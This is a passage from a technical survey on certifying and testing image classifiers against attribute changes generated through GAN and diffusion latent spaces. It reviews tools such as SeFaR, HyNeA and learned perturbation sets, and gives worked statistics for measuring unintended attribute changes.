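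The starting noise is the closest counterpart of a GAN's latent vector. As in a GAN, straight lines through this space leave the thin shell where the noise samples used in training lie. Some samplers also add fresh noise at every step, and a specification that uses one must either fix those draws or count them as further inputs.

The final image code is the easiest to verify because only the decoder runs after it. But each group of four numbers in the code mainly describes one 8 × 8 pixel patch, so the midpoint between the codes of two photographs decodes to roughly a double exposure.

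An author might subtract the text embedding of "a road" from that of "a road in heavy rain". The resulting direction probably includes darker skies and lit headlights, because photographs with rain in the caption tend to show them.

### Shifts, local directions and sliders

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited images by shifting the U-Net's bottleneck activations, which they called h-space. The bottleneck is the network's narrowest layer. They trained a small network to produce the shift, Δh, at each step, so that the final image would match a description such as "smiling face" while staying close to the original. The sampler combines two terms at each step, and applying the shift to both largely cancels the edit, so they applied it to only one. The same shift gave a similar edit on other images.

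In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models through the Lens of Riemannian Geometry*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) found directions without needing a description of the change. They took a noisy image partway through sampling and computed the Jacobian of the map from that image to the network's bottleneck. The Jacobian's leading singular vectors are the directions that change the bottleneck fastest. Moving along them made coarse changes at early sampling steps and finer changes at later ones. Each direction is specific to one image and one step, so someone has to look at the results and name it, as with GCert's numbered directions.

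*Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) changes the network's weights and leaves its inputs alone. To make an age slider, the method trains a small weight change Δ so that the model's noise prediction for "person" moves by

η·[prediction for "old person" − prediction for "young person"],

where η sets the strength. The user then runs the model with weights θ + αΔ and turns α up or down. To keep other traits fixed, the training repeats the contrast with each trait in both prompts, for example once for each of several ethnic groups. This protects only the traits that someone thought to list, a limit that it shares with subtracting a second attribute's normal in a GAN.

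A slider is convenient for a specification because the latent set is an interval of values for one number. That number has no unit, so the specification's author still has to calibrate it.

### Attributes that the model mixes

Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, measured how much different parts of Stable Diffusion mix attributes. They prompted the model with 1,000 nouns, such as "bear", and trained linear probes to predict people's ratings of each noun on 229 attributes, such as whether it is dangerous.

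Two attributes count as entangled for people if their ratings are positively or negatively correlated across the nouns. They count as entangled in the model if their probes have similar or opposite weights. The table gives the share of attribute pairs in each case.

| Where the probes read | Entangled only in the probes | Entangled only for people | Both agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP text encoder | 3.7% | 31.5% | 64.8% |
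| U-Net bottleneck | 10.1% | 19.0% | 70.9% |
| U-Net output | 20.2% | 4.0% | 75.8% |

The 229 attributes form about 26,000 pairs, so the last row implies that the probes fail to separate roughly 5,000 pairs that people distinguish. An author who used a probe's weights as a direction in the image code would therefore often change a second attribute too. The text encoder and the bottleneck look like better places to search for directions.

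However, the size of the difference is uncertain. A pair counts as entangled when the similarity of its two weight vectors is larger than random shuffling would usually produce, and random similarities shrink as the number of weights grows. The probes had about 120 weights at the text encoder and between 1,550 and 1,950 at the U-Net's output. The calculated threshold for entanglement is therefore a cosine similarity of about 0.15 at the text encoder but only about 0.04 at the output. This probably explains part of the trend in the first and second columns.

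The ratings also describe the word "bear", not the bears that the model drew. Braunstein and colleagues edited no images, so their result shows where a linear direction is likely to be mixed, but not how much a particular edit changes. Attributes of size, shape, colour and material were harder to predict than the others throughout the model, which is discouraging because many specifications concern these properties.

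### When an attribute settles

*The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) measures when during sampling an attribute of the image is settled. It compares a prompt such as "a wooden chair" with the same prompt plus an attribute, such as "with blue walls". At each step, it estimates the probability that the noisy image came from each prompt by comparing the model's noise predictions under both. The uncertainty is 1 bit when both prompts are equally likely, 0.47 bits when one is 90% likely, and near 0 once the attribute has settled.

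They also work out a simple case that suggests why some attributes settle first. Suppose the images for each prompt form a Gaussian cloud with variance v, noise included, and Δ is the difference between the two centres. The log-odds in favour of the correct prompt then average λ/2, where

λ = ‖Δ‖²/v.

Blue walls might change 1,000 numbers in the image code by 1 each, while a small cat might change only 100 by the same amount. When the variance v is 100, λ is 10 for the walls and 1 for the cat. The typical odds are then about 150 to 1 for the walls, which are nearly settled, and 1.6 to 1 for the cat. The cat becomes equally certain when v falls to 10.

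In Stable Diffusion 1.5, blue walls and a black-and-white style settled early in images of a chair, while a window and a cat settled late. For a sports car, "in the snow" settled early and a cat sitting on top settled late. The same order held for a portrait of a cat, and for the chair prompts in the larger Stable Diffusion XL. This is a small set of prompts, but the pattern agrees with the coarse-to-fine directions that Park and colleagues found.

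Timing is a difficulty for weather specifications. Snow is determined early in denoising, but so are spatial relations such as "next to a building", so a direction that adds snow from the first step can also change the layout of the street. A specification author can apply the direction only after the layout has formed, as is usual with Concept Sliders, but the snow may then be too light because much of the scene's overall colour is already set.

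Sometimes the intended attribute does not appear in the image. In one published example, the prompt included a cat but the picture has none. Handke and colleagues put this down to the model not following the prompt, and they checked by hand that it followed their chosen prompts well enough. They give no failure rate, so the example shows that the problem exists but not how often it occurs. A robustness test would count such a picture as a pass, since a missing cat can hardly cause a classifier to fail.

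### Why proofs stop at the sampler

Verifying a classifier on a diffusion model's images would require treating the sampler and the classifier as one function, containing perhaps 50 copies of the U-Net in a row. The U-Net's bottleneck alone outputs 81,920 numbers at each step, more than the 74,128 units in the whole decoder that ApproxLine handled. The U-Net also contains attention layers and smooth activation functions, which bend straight latent segments into curves, so ApproxLine's method of cutting segments at ReLU crossings does not apply.

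Bounds on ranges can handle curves, but their looseness may accumulate. If each of 50 steps made the range 10% too wide and these errors multiplied, the final range would be about 117 times as wide as it should be. With four steps it would be only 46% too wide, so a sampler with few steps is a more promising target, though each step would still be a large network with attention.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof that covers every image a diffusion sampler makes from a stated latent set, even for a small sampler. Some related guarantees exist, but they cover different things:

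- *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, found one verification framework for text-to-image diffusion, ProTIP. It assesses the robustness of the image model itself, as a probability.
- *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a diffusion model to predict which states a dynamical system can reach. With a stated confidence, at most a chosen share of states falls outside the predicted set. The states are those of the system, not images.
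- Diffusion-denoised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and classifies the result, as *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) describes. The certificate covers a ball of small pixel changes around the image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the analysis to many guided denoising steps.

The smoothing work comes closest because it certifies a computation that includes a diffusion sampler. The theorem needs only the final answers, so it applies however complicated the network is. But the sampler in that work removes noise from the input, and the certificate doesn't cover changes such as rain or a turned head.

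The same theorem could in principle apply to a slider. An author would add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to α, generate 1,000 images and classify them. If every answer agreed, the majority vote would be certified for slider values up to about 0.25 either side of the starting point. This takes 1,000 full sampling runs for each photograph, and because the certificate applies only to the majority vote, it can hide failures at individual slider values. For example, if the classifier fails whenever α lies between 0.30 and 0.31 and the starting point is 0.30, only about 4% of the draws land in that range, so the vote is still certified, with a smaller radius.

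### SeFaR: editing one feature at a time

Researchers therefore mostly test classifiers on individual generated images. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written requirement, for example that a car must not accelerate if there is a vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Its tool, SeFaR, takes 100 images that meet this condition and on which the network behaves correctly. A diffusion model that follows written editing instructions then changes one feature, such as the vehicle's colour, ten times per image, which gives 1,000 tests per feature.

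The features form a tree, from broad ones such as "background" down to specific ones such as "blue" or "truck". A vision-language model compares each failing image with its original and describes what changed. SeFaR groups these descriptions and tests the most frequent ones separately in the next round.

The experiments covered a simulated driving dataset, a NASA test rover and photographs from Mars rovers. On the driving requirement above, making the vehicle green caused failures in 39.7% of tests, making it blue in 11.3% and changing it to a truck in 10.5%. Green trucks caused failures in 25.5%, fewer than green vehicles in general. For three other driving requirements, replacing the whole background caused failures in 64% to 90% of tests.

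On average, 16.3% of tests exposed a failure. This overstates how often the networks fail under edits in general, because Mozumder and colleagues left out any combination of requirement and broad feature for which the first round found no failures.

The main check uses separate classifiers to test whether each edited image still meets the requirement's condition, and 93.4% passed. The pass rate fell to 71.4% for the lowest-scoring requirement when the edit changed the density of trees, but Mozumder and colleagues inspected examples and concluded that the classifiers were too strict.

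The study has no comparable check that the rest of the picture stayed the same. The editor is instructed to preserve it, and the study could have calculated a rate of unwanted changes from the vision-language model's descriptions, but it does not report one.

The missing rate matters, for example, for a requirement that forbids steering left when a car is in the leftmost lane and not at an intersection. Adding a traffic-light pole to the background caused failures in 26.7% of tests. A traffic light suggests an intersection, so the requirement may no longer have applied to some of these images. The classifiers that check the condition are about 94.5% accurate on this dataset and could have missed such cases.

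### HyNeA: searching for a failure

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, which generates an image from noise and then looks for a nearby version that the classifier gets wrong, without varying a named feature. HyNeA keeps the diffusion model's weights frozen and attaches a trainable copy of some of the model's blocks. For each image, it adjusts the copy to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer, with a penalty on the pixel distance from the original image.

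The search succeeded every time on ImageNet classifiers, a face-attribute classifier and a detector of objects in street scenes. The search stops when the classifier's answer changes, so its 100% success rate does not measure how often the classifier fails in use. On ImageNet, it needed about 17 to 25 evaluations of the classifier per test, compared with roughly 2,500 for Mimicry, an older method that mixes StyleGAN latent vectors.

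On ImageNet, people judged that 78.7% of the altered images still showed the original class. The closest measure of unwanted changes comes from the face images. When the search flipped one of the classifier's 40 attribute predictions, 11% of the others flipped too, or about four per face. Because the classifier under test made those predictions, it is unclear how many of the extra flips were its mistakes and how many were real changes in the face.

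A further problem is that the human study did not include the faces. If the search flips the classifier's "smiling" prediction, the generator may have drawn a smile, in which case the classifier is right. Weissl and colleagues report that the edits concentrate on regions relevant to the attribute, but a real change of expression would affect the same regions.

### What a test and a certificate add to each other

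SeFaR's edits that added strong winds or sun glare to Mars photographs caused no failures. If 1,000 tests were independent, the failure rate would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But each photograph supplies ten of the tests, so the bound for new photographs could be as weak as 3%. Both bounds apply only to the images that this editor tends to generate for this instruction.

A certificate would also cover the cases between the tests. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) bounds a steering network's output over a family of driving conditions that vary only in strength. It divides the range of strengths into pieces, bounds the output on each, and takes the worst bound. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the permitted error, which may only mean that the bound was loose.

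A test can disprove a claim that a certificate does not cover. If a person confirms that SeFaR's green vehicles are still within 10 metres, the network's failures on them show that it is sensitive to colour, even if the editor has other faults. A proof over a small generator would have missed this unless the generator could produce green vehicles. Tests also work on networks and images far too large for today's verifiers.

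A verifier can use a diffusion model for changes such as fog, where a blend of the clear image and the fully changed one is good enough. The diffusion model generates the foggy image once, and the verifier then bounds the classifier's output on every blend of the two images, without having to analyze the diffusion sampler.

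## Testing that only the intended attribute changes

Like the SeFaR study, most work that certifies robustness along a latent direction does not measure how often unintended changes occur. A reviewer can estimate that rate without a verifier by measuring how much each attribute changes across many decoded images.

### The attribute-change table

The procedure needs only the generator, the direction and a way to measure each attribute.

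1. List the attributes that should stay fixed and set a tolerance for each before decoding any images. For a 7 that turns by up to 10 degrees, the list might include stroke thickness, with a tolerance of 0.2 pixels.
2. Draw about 300 starting images at random from those that the certificates will cover.
3. From each start, move to a random point on the segment and decode it. Measure every attribute there, at the start and at the far end.
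4. For each attribute, record the average size of the change, the largest change, and the number of images outside the tolerance.

The toy generator's third coordinate, z₃, makes the crossbar 6 + z₃ pixels long. The table compares three directions, each followed until the 7 has turned by 10 degrees.

| Direction | Rotation | Thickness | Crossbar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first estimate, (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 10° | +0.5 px | +0.5 px |
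| estimate with thickness subtracted | 10° | 0 | +0.5 px |
| z₁ axis | 10° | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are both in pixels but aren't directly comparable, because across the generator's images the standard deviation is 0.5 pixels for thickness and 1 pixel for crossbar length. Measured in standard deviations, the first estimate changes rotation by 1, thickness by 1 and crossbar length by 0.5, so it is as much a thickness direction as a rotation direction.

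These rows hold for every starting image because each attribute changes at a constant rate. Attributes change less regularly in real generators. If the thickness is 2 + 0.5·z₂ + 0.3·z₁² pixels, the same 10-degree turn along z₁ changes the thickness by an amount that depends on the starting value of z₁.

| Starting point | Rotation | Thickness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z₁ = −1.5 | 10° | −0.6 px |
| z₁ = −0.5 | 10° | 0 |
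| z₁ = 0.5 | 10° | +0.6 px |

The absolute changes in thickness average 0.4 pixels, and the largest is 0.6. The signed changes average 0 because they cancel, so that average alone would make the direction look clean. In the middle row, the stroke thins by 0.075 pixels halfway through the turn and recovers by the end. The procedure includes a random point on each segment as well as the far end to catch changes like this.

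A fair comparison between directions also requires that they change the intended attribute by the same amount. In the face tests by Weissl and colleagues, the older method Mimicry flipped only 1% of the non-target attributes, while HyNeA flipped 11%. But Mimicry also flipped the target attribute in only 1% of its attempts, so it had hardly changed the faces.

*StyleSpace Analysis* measures unintended changes with a metric called Attribute Dependency. For grey hair, it starts from faces with little grey hair and searches for the edit strength that moves the grey-hair classifier's score by a set amount. It then records how far every other attribute's score moved, divided by that score's standard deviation over 500,000 generated images. It discards any face whose grey-hair score doesn't move by the set amount within 20 search steps. A reviewer of a specification should report how many faces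 this removes, because the direction works worst on them.

Attribute Dependency has a mean version and a maximum version. If a direction moves one of 30 other attributes by a full standard deviation and leaves the rest alone, the mean is 0.03 and the maximum is 1. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* also condenses the unintended changes into one overall number for each direction, which helps to rank directions but can hide the same kind of failure. (*Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) compares its directions with those of InterFaceGAN.)

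The table need not be symmetric. *InterFaceGAN* measured score changes on 2,000 faces for each generator. On PGGAN, moving along the glasses direction raised the age score a lot, while moving along the age direction barely changed the glasses score. The dot product of two normals is the same in either order, so it cannot show this difference. The difference may arise because PGGAN rarely generates glasses, so most faces start too far from having them for an age edit to bring them close.

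### Checking order and the label

The reviewer can check order on a smaller sample, perhaps 30 starting images with several points on each segment. A useful statistic is the largest drop, the furthest the intended attribute falls below a value it had already reached. If the measured rotation is 0, 6, 14, 11 and 10 degrees at five evenly spaced points, the largest drop is 4 degrees, even though both endpoints are correct. The largest drop also catches reversals within the intended range, which GCert's rectangle test misses.

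Measurement error limits how closely the points can be spaced. Suppose the angle estimator's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 1.4 degrees, so a true rise of 1 degree will look like a fall about 24% of the time. With points 3 degrees apart, this happens about 2% of the time.

To check label preservation, the reviewer can ask people which class each decoded image shows, with "none of these" as an option. Asking "is this still a 7?" would suggest the expected answer. Two people should judge each image, and a disagreement should count as a failure, because the specification requires one correct answer at every point. At the 1.2 cents a rating that Balakrishnan and colleagues paid, 600 ratings for 300 images would cost about 7 dollars.

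### What 300 clean samples show

An image is a violation if any fixed attribute leaves its tolerance or the label changes. If the true violation rate is p, the chance that n independent samples contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, so if the reviewer finds no violations in 300 images, the rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no violations, the limit is roughly 3/n. If 3 of the 300 images are violations, the upper limit rises to about 2.6%.

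The samples must be independent, so the procedure takes one random point from each of 300 starting images. Taking 30 points from each of 10 faces would also give 300 images, but only 10 independent faces. If none of the 10 shows a fault, as many as 26% of faces could still have a faulty segment.

Even independent samples can miss the worst point. Suppose the crossbar of the 7 vanishes when z₁ lies between 0.500 and 0.502, which turns the digit into a 1. That interval is 0.2% of a segment from 0 to 1, so the chance that 300 random points all miss it is 0.998³⁰⁰, or 55%. Finding it with 95% probability takes about 1,500 points.

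A verifier has to consider every point, including those in that short stretch. If the classifier correctly reads the 1 there, the verifier will return a counterexample that is an excess. If the classifier still answers "7", the certificate will cover images for which that answer is wrong.

In a latent ball with hundreds of dimensions, the bad region may occupy far less than 0.2% of the volume, and random sampling will almost never find it. An optimiser can instead search for the point with the largest unintended change. It may find only a local maximum, so a failed search does not prove that the set has no bad region. For small generators, ApproxLine can use an attribute network to check a whole line segment.

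### Choosing a measuring instrument

An attribute classifier can measure dozens of attributes on thousands of images with little effort, but it learns the correlations in its training photographs. *StyleSpace Analysis* gives the example of a lipstick classifier that detects lipstick on women's faces but may report none on a man who is wearing it. The paper's grey-hair classifier has a similar problem with women.

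The method therefore uses the change in the classifier's logit, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability, rather than its yes-or-no answer. The logit also makes some changes easier to see than the probability does. A clear change from light to heavy lipstick might raise the logit from 5 to 7 but the probability only from 99.3% to 99.9%.

Measuring changes in classifier scores removes a constant bias but not every bias. If the lipstick classifier responds to face shape, an edit that changes only face shape will still change the lipstick score. A reviewer can estimate this error with real photographs. For example, if 50 people are photographed with and without glasses, any average change in their age scores comes from the classifier rather than the generator.

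Classifier logits can also shift with small changes in hair or background texture, so tiny entries in the table may mean nothing. Classifiers become unreliable on unrealistic images too. *StyleSpace Analysis* finds that the logit rises almost steadily with the strength of an attribute only while the images look realistic.

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to fill in an attribute-change table over 1,000 images. The edited attribute changed most in each case. Using CLIP avoids training a separate classifier for each attribute, and a reviewer can add an attribute by describing it in words. But CLIP learned from captioned photographs, in which attributes also occur together, so it probably has similar biases.

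Geometric measurement avoids learned correlations. A short program can find the angle of a digit's main stroke and divide the stroke's area by its length to get the thickness. The method suits position, size, angle and average brightness, but age, expression and identity have no comparable formula.

Human raters can judge nearly any visible attribute, but they may disagree about small changes, and the cost grows quickly. Five people rating 40 attributes on 600 images (the start and far end of 300 segments) would give 120,000 ratings, which would cost 1,440 dollars at 1.2 cents each. A sensible compromise is to use classifiers for the full table and have people rate a random sample of it, plus a separate group of the images with the largest measured changes.

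### Disentanglement scores

Researchers often summarise a generator with a disentanglement score. The usual scores need images with known attributes and a latent vector for each image.

- The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much each latent coordinate reveals about each attribute. For each attribute, it subtracts the second most informative coordinate's value from the most informative one's and divides by the attribute's entropy, a measure of how much the attribute varies. The score is the average over all attributes.
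- DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It trains a model to predict each attribute from the latent vector and records how much each coordinate contributes. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate helps to predict only one attribute. Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one coordinate. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.
- The FactorVAE score holds one attribute fixed in a batch of images and finds the coordinate that varies least, relative to its usual variation. After many batches, it assigns each coordinate to the attribute that most often made it the least variable. The score is the share of batches for which this assignment identifies the fixed attribute.

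All three normally range from 0 to 1, except DCI's prediction component, which some papers report as an error. A high score is a reason to prefer one generator over another, but it does not show that a particular direction changes only the intended attribute.

DCI's disentanglement score can be high even when one coordinate is entangled, partly because the score averages over coordinates. Suppose a generator has ten coordinates and ten attributes. Nine coordinates each predict one attribute, and the tenth contributes equally to predicting rotation and thickness. Each of the nine scores 1, and the tenth scores 1 − log₁₀2 = 0.70. If all ten have equal weight, the overall score is 0.97, even though the specification's author may have chosen the tenth coordinate, which changes two attributes.

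The FactorVAE score can be perfect when a direction is entangled. Let r and t be rotation and thickness, measured in standard deviations, and let the latent coordinates be c₁ = r and c₂ = t + 0.3r. When r is fixed, c₁ does not vary. When t is fixed, the variance of c₂ falls to about 8% of its usual value, while that of c₁ is unchanged. The least variable coordinate therefore identifies the fixed attribute every time, and the score is 1. But t = c₂ − 0.3c₁, so raising c₁ with c₂ held fixed thins the stroke as well as rotating it. In the toy generator, rotating the stroke 10 degrees this way thins it by 0.15 pixels.

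MIG can still give a high score when one coordinate carries information about two attributes, as long as no other coordinate carries information about either. These scores also describe individual coordinates, while many specifications use a direction that combines hundreds of them, such as the normal to the boundary between images with and without glasses.

### An analysis-of-variance audit

In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) tests a generator by varying its settings according to a plan. The audit runs a vision model on the generated images, computes the model's loss (its error on each image), and uses analysis of variance (ANOVA) to find which settings explain the differences in loss. For each setting, ANOVA gives an F-statistic, the variation in loss between groups of images with different values of that setting divided by the variation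 within the groups. If the setting has no effect, F is usually near 1.

Sarkar built two programs that draw coloured shapes. In one, each setting controls only its own attribute. In the other, the style setting also changes the object's size, making rough objects 30% larger and sketchy ones 21% smaller. The table gives the F-statistics for both.

| Setting | Separate settings | Style also changes size |
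| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Colour | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Size | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| Style | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Position | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The rise for style and the fall for size would be expected if style had taken over part of the effect of size. But F for shape also fell, from 8.7 to 4.6, although Sarkar had planted no link between style and shape. A reviewer who treated every large shift as a leak would therefore have wrongly reported one between style and shape. The results are for one pair of generators, with no repeated runs to show how much the values vary by chance.

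The audit also relies on a comparison that is rarely available. With only the right-hand column, a reviewer could not tell whether changing the style also changes the object's size or whether the vision model is sensitive to style itself. The reviewer would also miss any unintended change in an attribute that doesn't affect the model's loss.

ANOVA on the measured attributes avoids these problems. Suppose the size setting is fixed at 10 pixels and the generator draws 20 objects in each of three styles. The average sizes are 10 pixels for plain, 13 for rough and 7.9 for sketchy, with a standard deviation of 1 pixel within each style. The mean square between groups is 20·(0.3² + 2.7² + 2.4²)/2 = 131, and the mean square within groups is 1, so F is 131. Without a leak, F would be about 1, so the reviewer needs no clean generator for comparison.

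Sarkar's version tests one setting at a time. If rough style enlarged circles and shrank squares by the same amount, the average size would stay the same and F would not detect the effect, much as the signed changes cancelled in the toy table. Sarkar suggests multi-way ANOVA for such interactions. The audit also covers only the settings the generator exposes.

### What people see in generated test images

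Several studies have asked people whether generated images are still valid and still show the original class. Most of these images come from test generators, which search for inputs a classifier gets wrong.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared five such tools using judgments from 220 people. Every tool started from images of one class, the digit 5 for the digit tasks and pizza for ImageNet. Two people judged each generated image, and the researchers dropped images on which the two disagreed. The table shows three of the tools. In each cell, the first figure is the share of images people judged valid, and the second is the share of those valid images that kept their label.

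| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sinvad | latent vector | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | generator's early layers | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |

The 9% is the most striking result. Sinvad produced 100 house-number images. People agreed on 74 and judged 67 of those valid, but only about 6 of the 67 still showed a 5. The rest of the 67 looked like real house numbers with a different digit. Two automated validity checkers accepted all 100 images because they tested only whether an image resembled the training data. The ImageNet figures are weaker evidence, since each tool produced only 20 images and people agreed on 10 of Sinvad's.

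In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) applied one search method to three kinds of generator, and 364 people judged the results. The search adds random noise to a latent vector, keeps the versions that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the right answer, and recombines them until the classifier's answer changes. The table gives the results for the larger of two starting noise levels, in the same format as before.

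| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 74%, 49% | 70%, 63% | 40%, 34% |
| House numbers | 39%, 31% | 36%, 50% | 23%, 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31%, 33% | 32%, 23% | 62%, 69% |
| Teddy bears | 100%, 64% | 84%, 32% | 94%, 56% |
| Pizza | 80%, 75% | 87%, 51% | 100%, 86% |

The diffusion model did best on CIFAR-10 and pizza and worst on both kinds of digit. The VAE's high figures for teddy bears and pizza come from only 14 and 25 images, because the classifier recognised few of the VAE's starting images. The validity shares are not directly comparable with Riccio and Tonella's, because here an image counts against the tool if the two people disagreed about it.

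Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that a tenfold increase in the noise level made images less valid or less likely to keep their label. They kept each latent value within the range they had observed for the generator, which may have helped. Still, a small latent step evidently does not guarantee that the label stays the same.

These shares don't measure how often latent changes alter labels, because the tools kept only images that changed the classifier's answer. Suppose a generator decodes 10,000 images, 100 of which really show a new digit. The classifier classifies all 100 correctly but misclassifies 50 of the other 9,900. Only a third of the 150 images with a changed answer kept their label, although 99% of all the images did. A verifier's counterexamples are selected in a similar way, so the low shares are a better guide to what a counterexample may look like than to the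 quality of a whole segment.

*DILLEMA* (2025), a later study that sampled from all its generated images, found a much higher share. People checked 300 random images that the tool had altered for classification tests, and 299 kept their label. The change of method may also account for some of the difference. In driving scenes, the road was preserved in 98.9% of cases and vehicles in all 24 on which the raters agreed. Pedestrians were preserved in 11 of 13, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 98%.

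In the human study by Weissl and colleagues, HyNeA scored 78.7% for label preservation, compared with 28.7% for Mimicry and 46.3% for GIFTbench, a tool that perturbs a diffusion model's latent vectors. But the study had only 20 valid responses, and the GIFTbench figure is based on four images. Agreement between raters was also modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

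## Checking coverage and reading the verdict

Inspecting decoded images can reveal pictures that don't belong in the set, but not real images that the generator never produces. To look for omissions, an author can search the stated latent set for a close match to each real photograph of the intended change, as in the taxiing study. The most useful photographs are pairs showing the same subject before and after the change, because they can also be used to train the generator and set the size of the latent set.

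### Learning a set from pairs of images

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter developed this approach in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2021). They train a conditional VAE on pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ shows the same subject as x after the change, such as a street in clear weather and then in fog. The VAE learns the set of changed versions of x, which they call the perturbation set of x.

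- The encoder takes both images and gives a mean μ(x, x̃) and a spread for the latent vector that describes the change between them.
- The prior network takes only x and gives a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for the changes that x is likely to undergo.
- The decoder takes x and a latent vector z and draws a changed image g(z, x).

The decoder learns to reproduce x̃, while a training penalty keeps the encoder's distribution close to the prior network's. The prior network is necessary because an author who writes a specification for a new photograph has no x̃ to give the encoder. The latent set for x is a ball around the prior's mean, with each coordinate measured in units of the prior's spread:

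z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u, with ‖u‖ ≤ ε.

Training on pairs addresses the problem of a generator gradually changing one person into another as the head turns, because that generator would produce the wrong x̃. But the learned set, like a path between two photographs, includes every difference within the pairs, such as a change in traffic between the clear photograph and the foggy one.

The method may not need many pairs per image. On handwritten digits that a program had rotated, resized and moved, training with one altered copy of each digit gave about the same approximation error as training with unlimited copies (0.10 against 0.11). With five copies per digit, the other measures matched too. Real changes are harder to collect. For lighting, Wong and Kolter used an existing collection of about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions.

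### Choosing the radius from held-out pairs

To set ε, Wong and Kolter encode pairs that they kept out of training and take the largest distance from the prior's mean:

ε = maxᵢ ‖(μ(xᵢ, x̃ᵢ) − μ(xᵢ)) / σ(xᵢ)‖.

Suppose the latent vector has two coordinates and, for one photograph, the prior has mean (0, 0) and spread (1, 0.5). If the encoder places the foggy version at (3, 2), the scaled vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the other held-out pairs have lengths of 2, 3.5 and 7, the radius is 7.

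Under this rule, if new images come from the same source as the n held-out ones, the chance that a new image has a pair beyond the largest held-out distance is about 1/(n + 1). On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter held out 1,000 images, so this would happen to about one new image in 1,000. For lighting they held out 25 scenes, so about one new scene in 26 could fall outside. The rule gives no assurance about kinds of change missing from the pairs.

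The CIFAR-10 experiment covered 12 corruptions, including blurs, snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression. The radius was 28, although half of the changes lay within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. A few extreme pairs therefore determined the size of the ball. Wong and Kolter accept this because they would rather include too much than miss a possible attack. Their research group, Locus Lab (2020), explains that a larger radius may let in unrealistic changes, while a smaller one may leave out real ones.

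A smaller radius can leave out whole kinds of change. At a radius of 5, the ball contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but no snow, frost, fog, elastic distortion or glass blur. Using randomised smoothing in the latent space, Wong and Kolter certified up to 39.4% of test images at a radius of 3.9 and none at 10.2. Certifying an image at 10.2 would have required all 10,000 noisy votes to agree, even at their largest noise level. A reader who saw only "certified against common corruptions" might wrongly assume that this included snow.

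### What the two formal conditions guarantee

Wong and Kolter define two conditions for a good learned set. The necessary subset condition requires that, for a pair (x, x̃), the set contains an image within distance δ of x̃. This limits omissions but is easy to satisfy, since, as Locus Lab points out, the set of all possible images meets it perfectly. The sufficient likelihood condition requires the model to give x̃ a high enough average likelihood over latent vectors drawn at random from the ball.

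They measured how well three learned sets satisfy these conditions on test images. For each pair, an optimiser searched the ball for the latent vector whose image is closest to x̃, starting from the encoder's estimate. On the digits, this search cut the error from 0.29 to 0.11. It may still miss the closest image, so the measured error is an upper bound on the true error. The table gives average squared pixel differences from x̃.

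| Change | Closest image found | Average image in the ball | Farthest image found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| digits rotated, resized and moved | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| 12 corruptions of CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| lighting of real scenes | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

The digit errors go above 1, so the pixel values in that row can't run from 0 to 1, and the row is not comparable with the others. The paper's full table swaps the labels of the last two lighting figures, which is clear because the average as labeled exceeds the maximum. In every row, the closest image is at most a quarter as far from x̃ as the average image, which suggests that the set contains the particular change in each pair.

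Wong and Kolter also prove that training leads to both conditions. For the necessary subset condition, suppose that the encoder's distribution for one pair gives an average squared error of e. The ball that holds 95% of that distribution must contain a point with an error of at most e/0.95, because otherwise the ball alone would push the average above e. The training penalty keeps the encoder's distribution near the prior, so this point also lies within a calculable distance of the prior's mean.

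The theorem is correct, but it covers only pairs on which the model has reached a low training loss. The radius it gives also grows with the size of the latent vector, while the experiments use the radius from held-out pairs. The measured errors are therefore better evidence about the sets that Wong and Kolter used.

Neither condition rules out excess. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that is zero except for a narrow spike. If the spike is 100 units high and 0.0002 wide, the average error is below 0.01. Training reduces the average error, so a well-trained model could still decode one point in the ball to an image unrelated to x.

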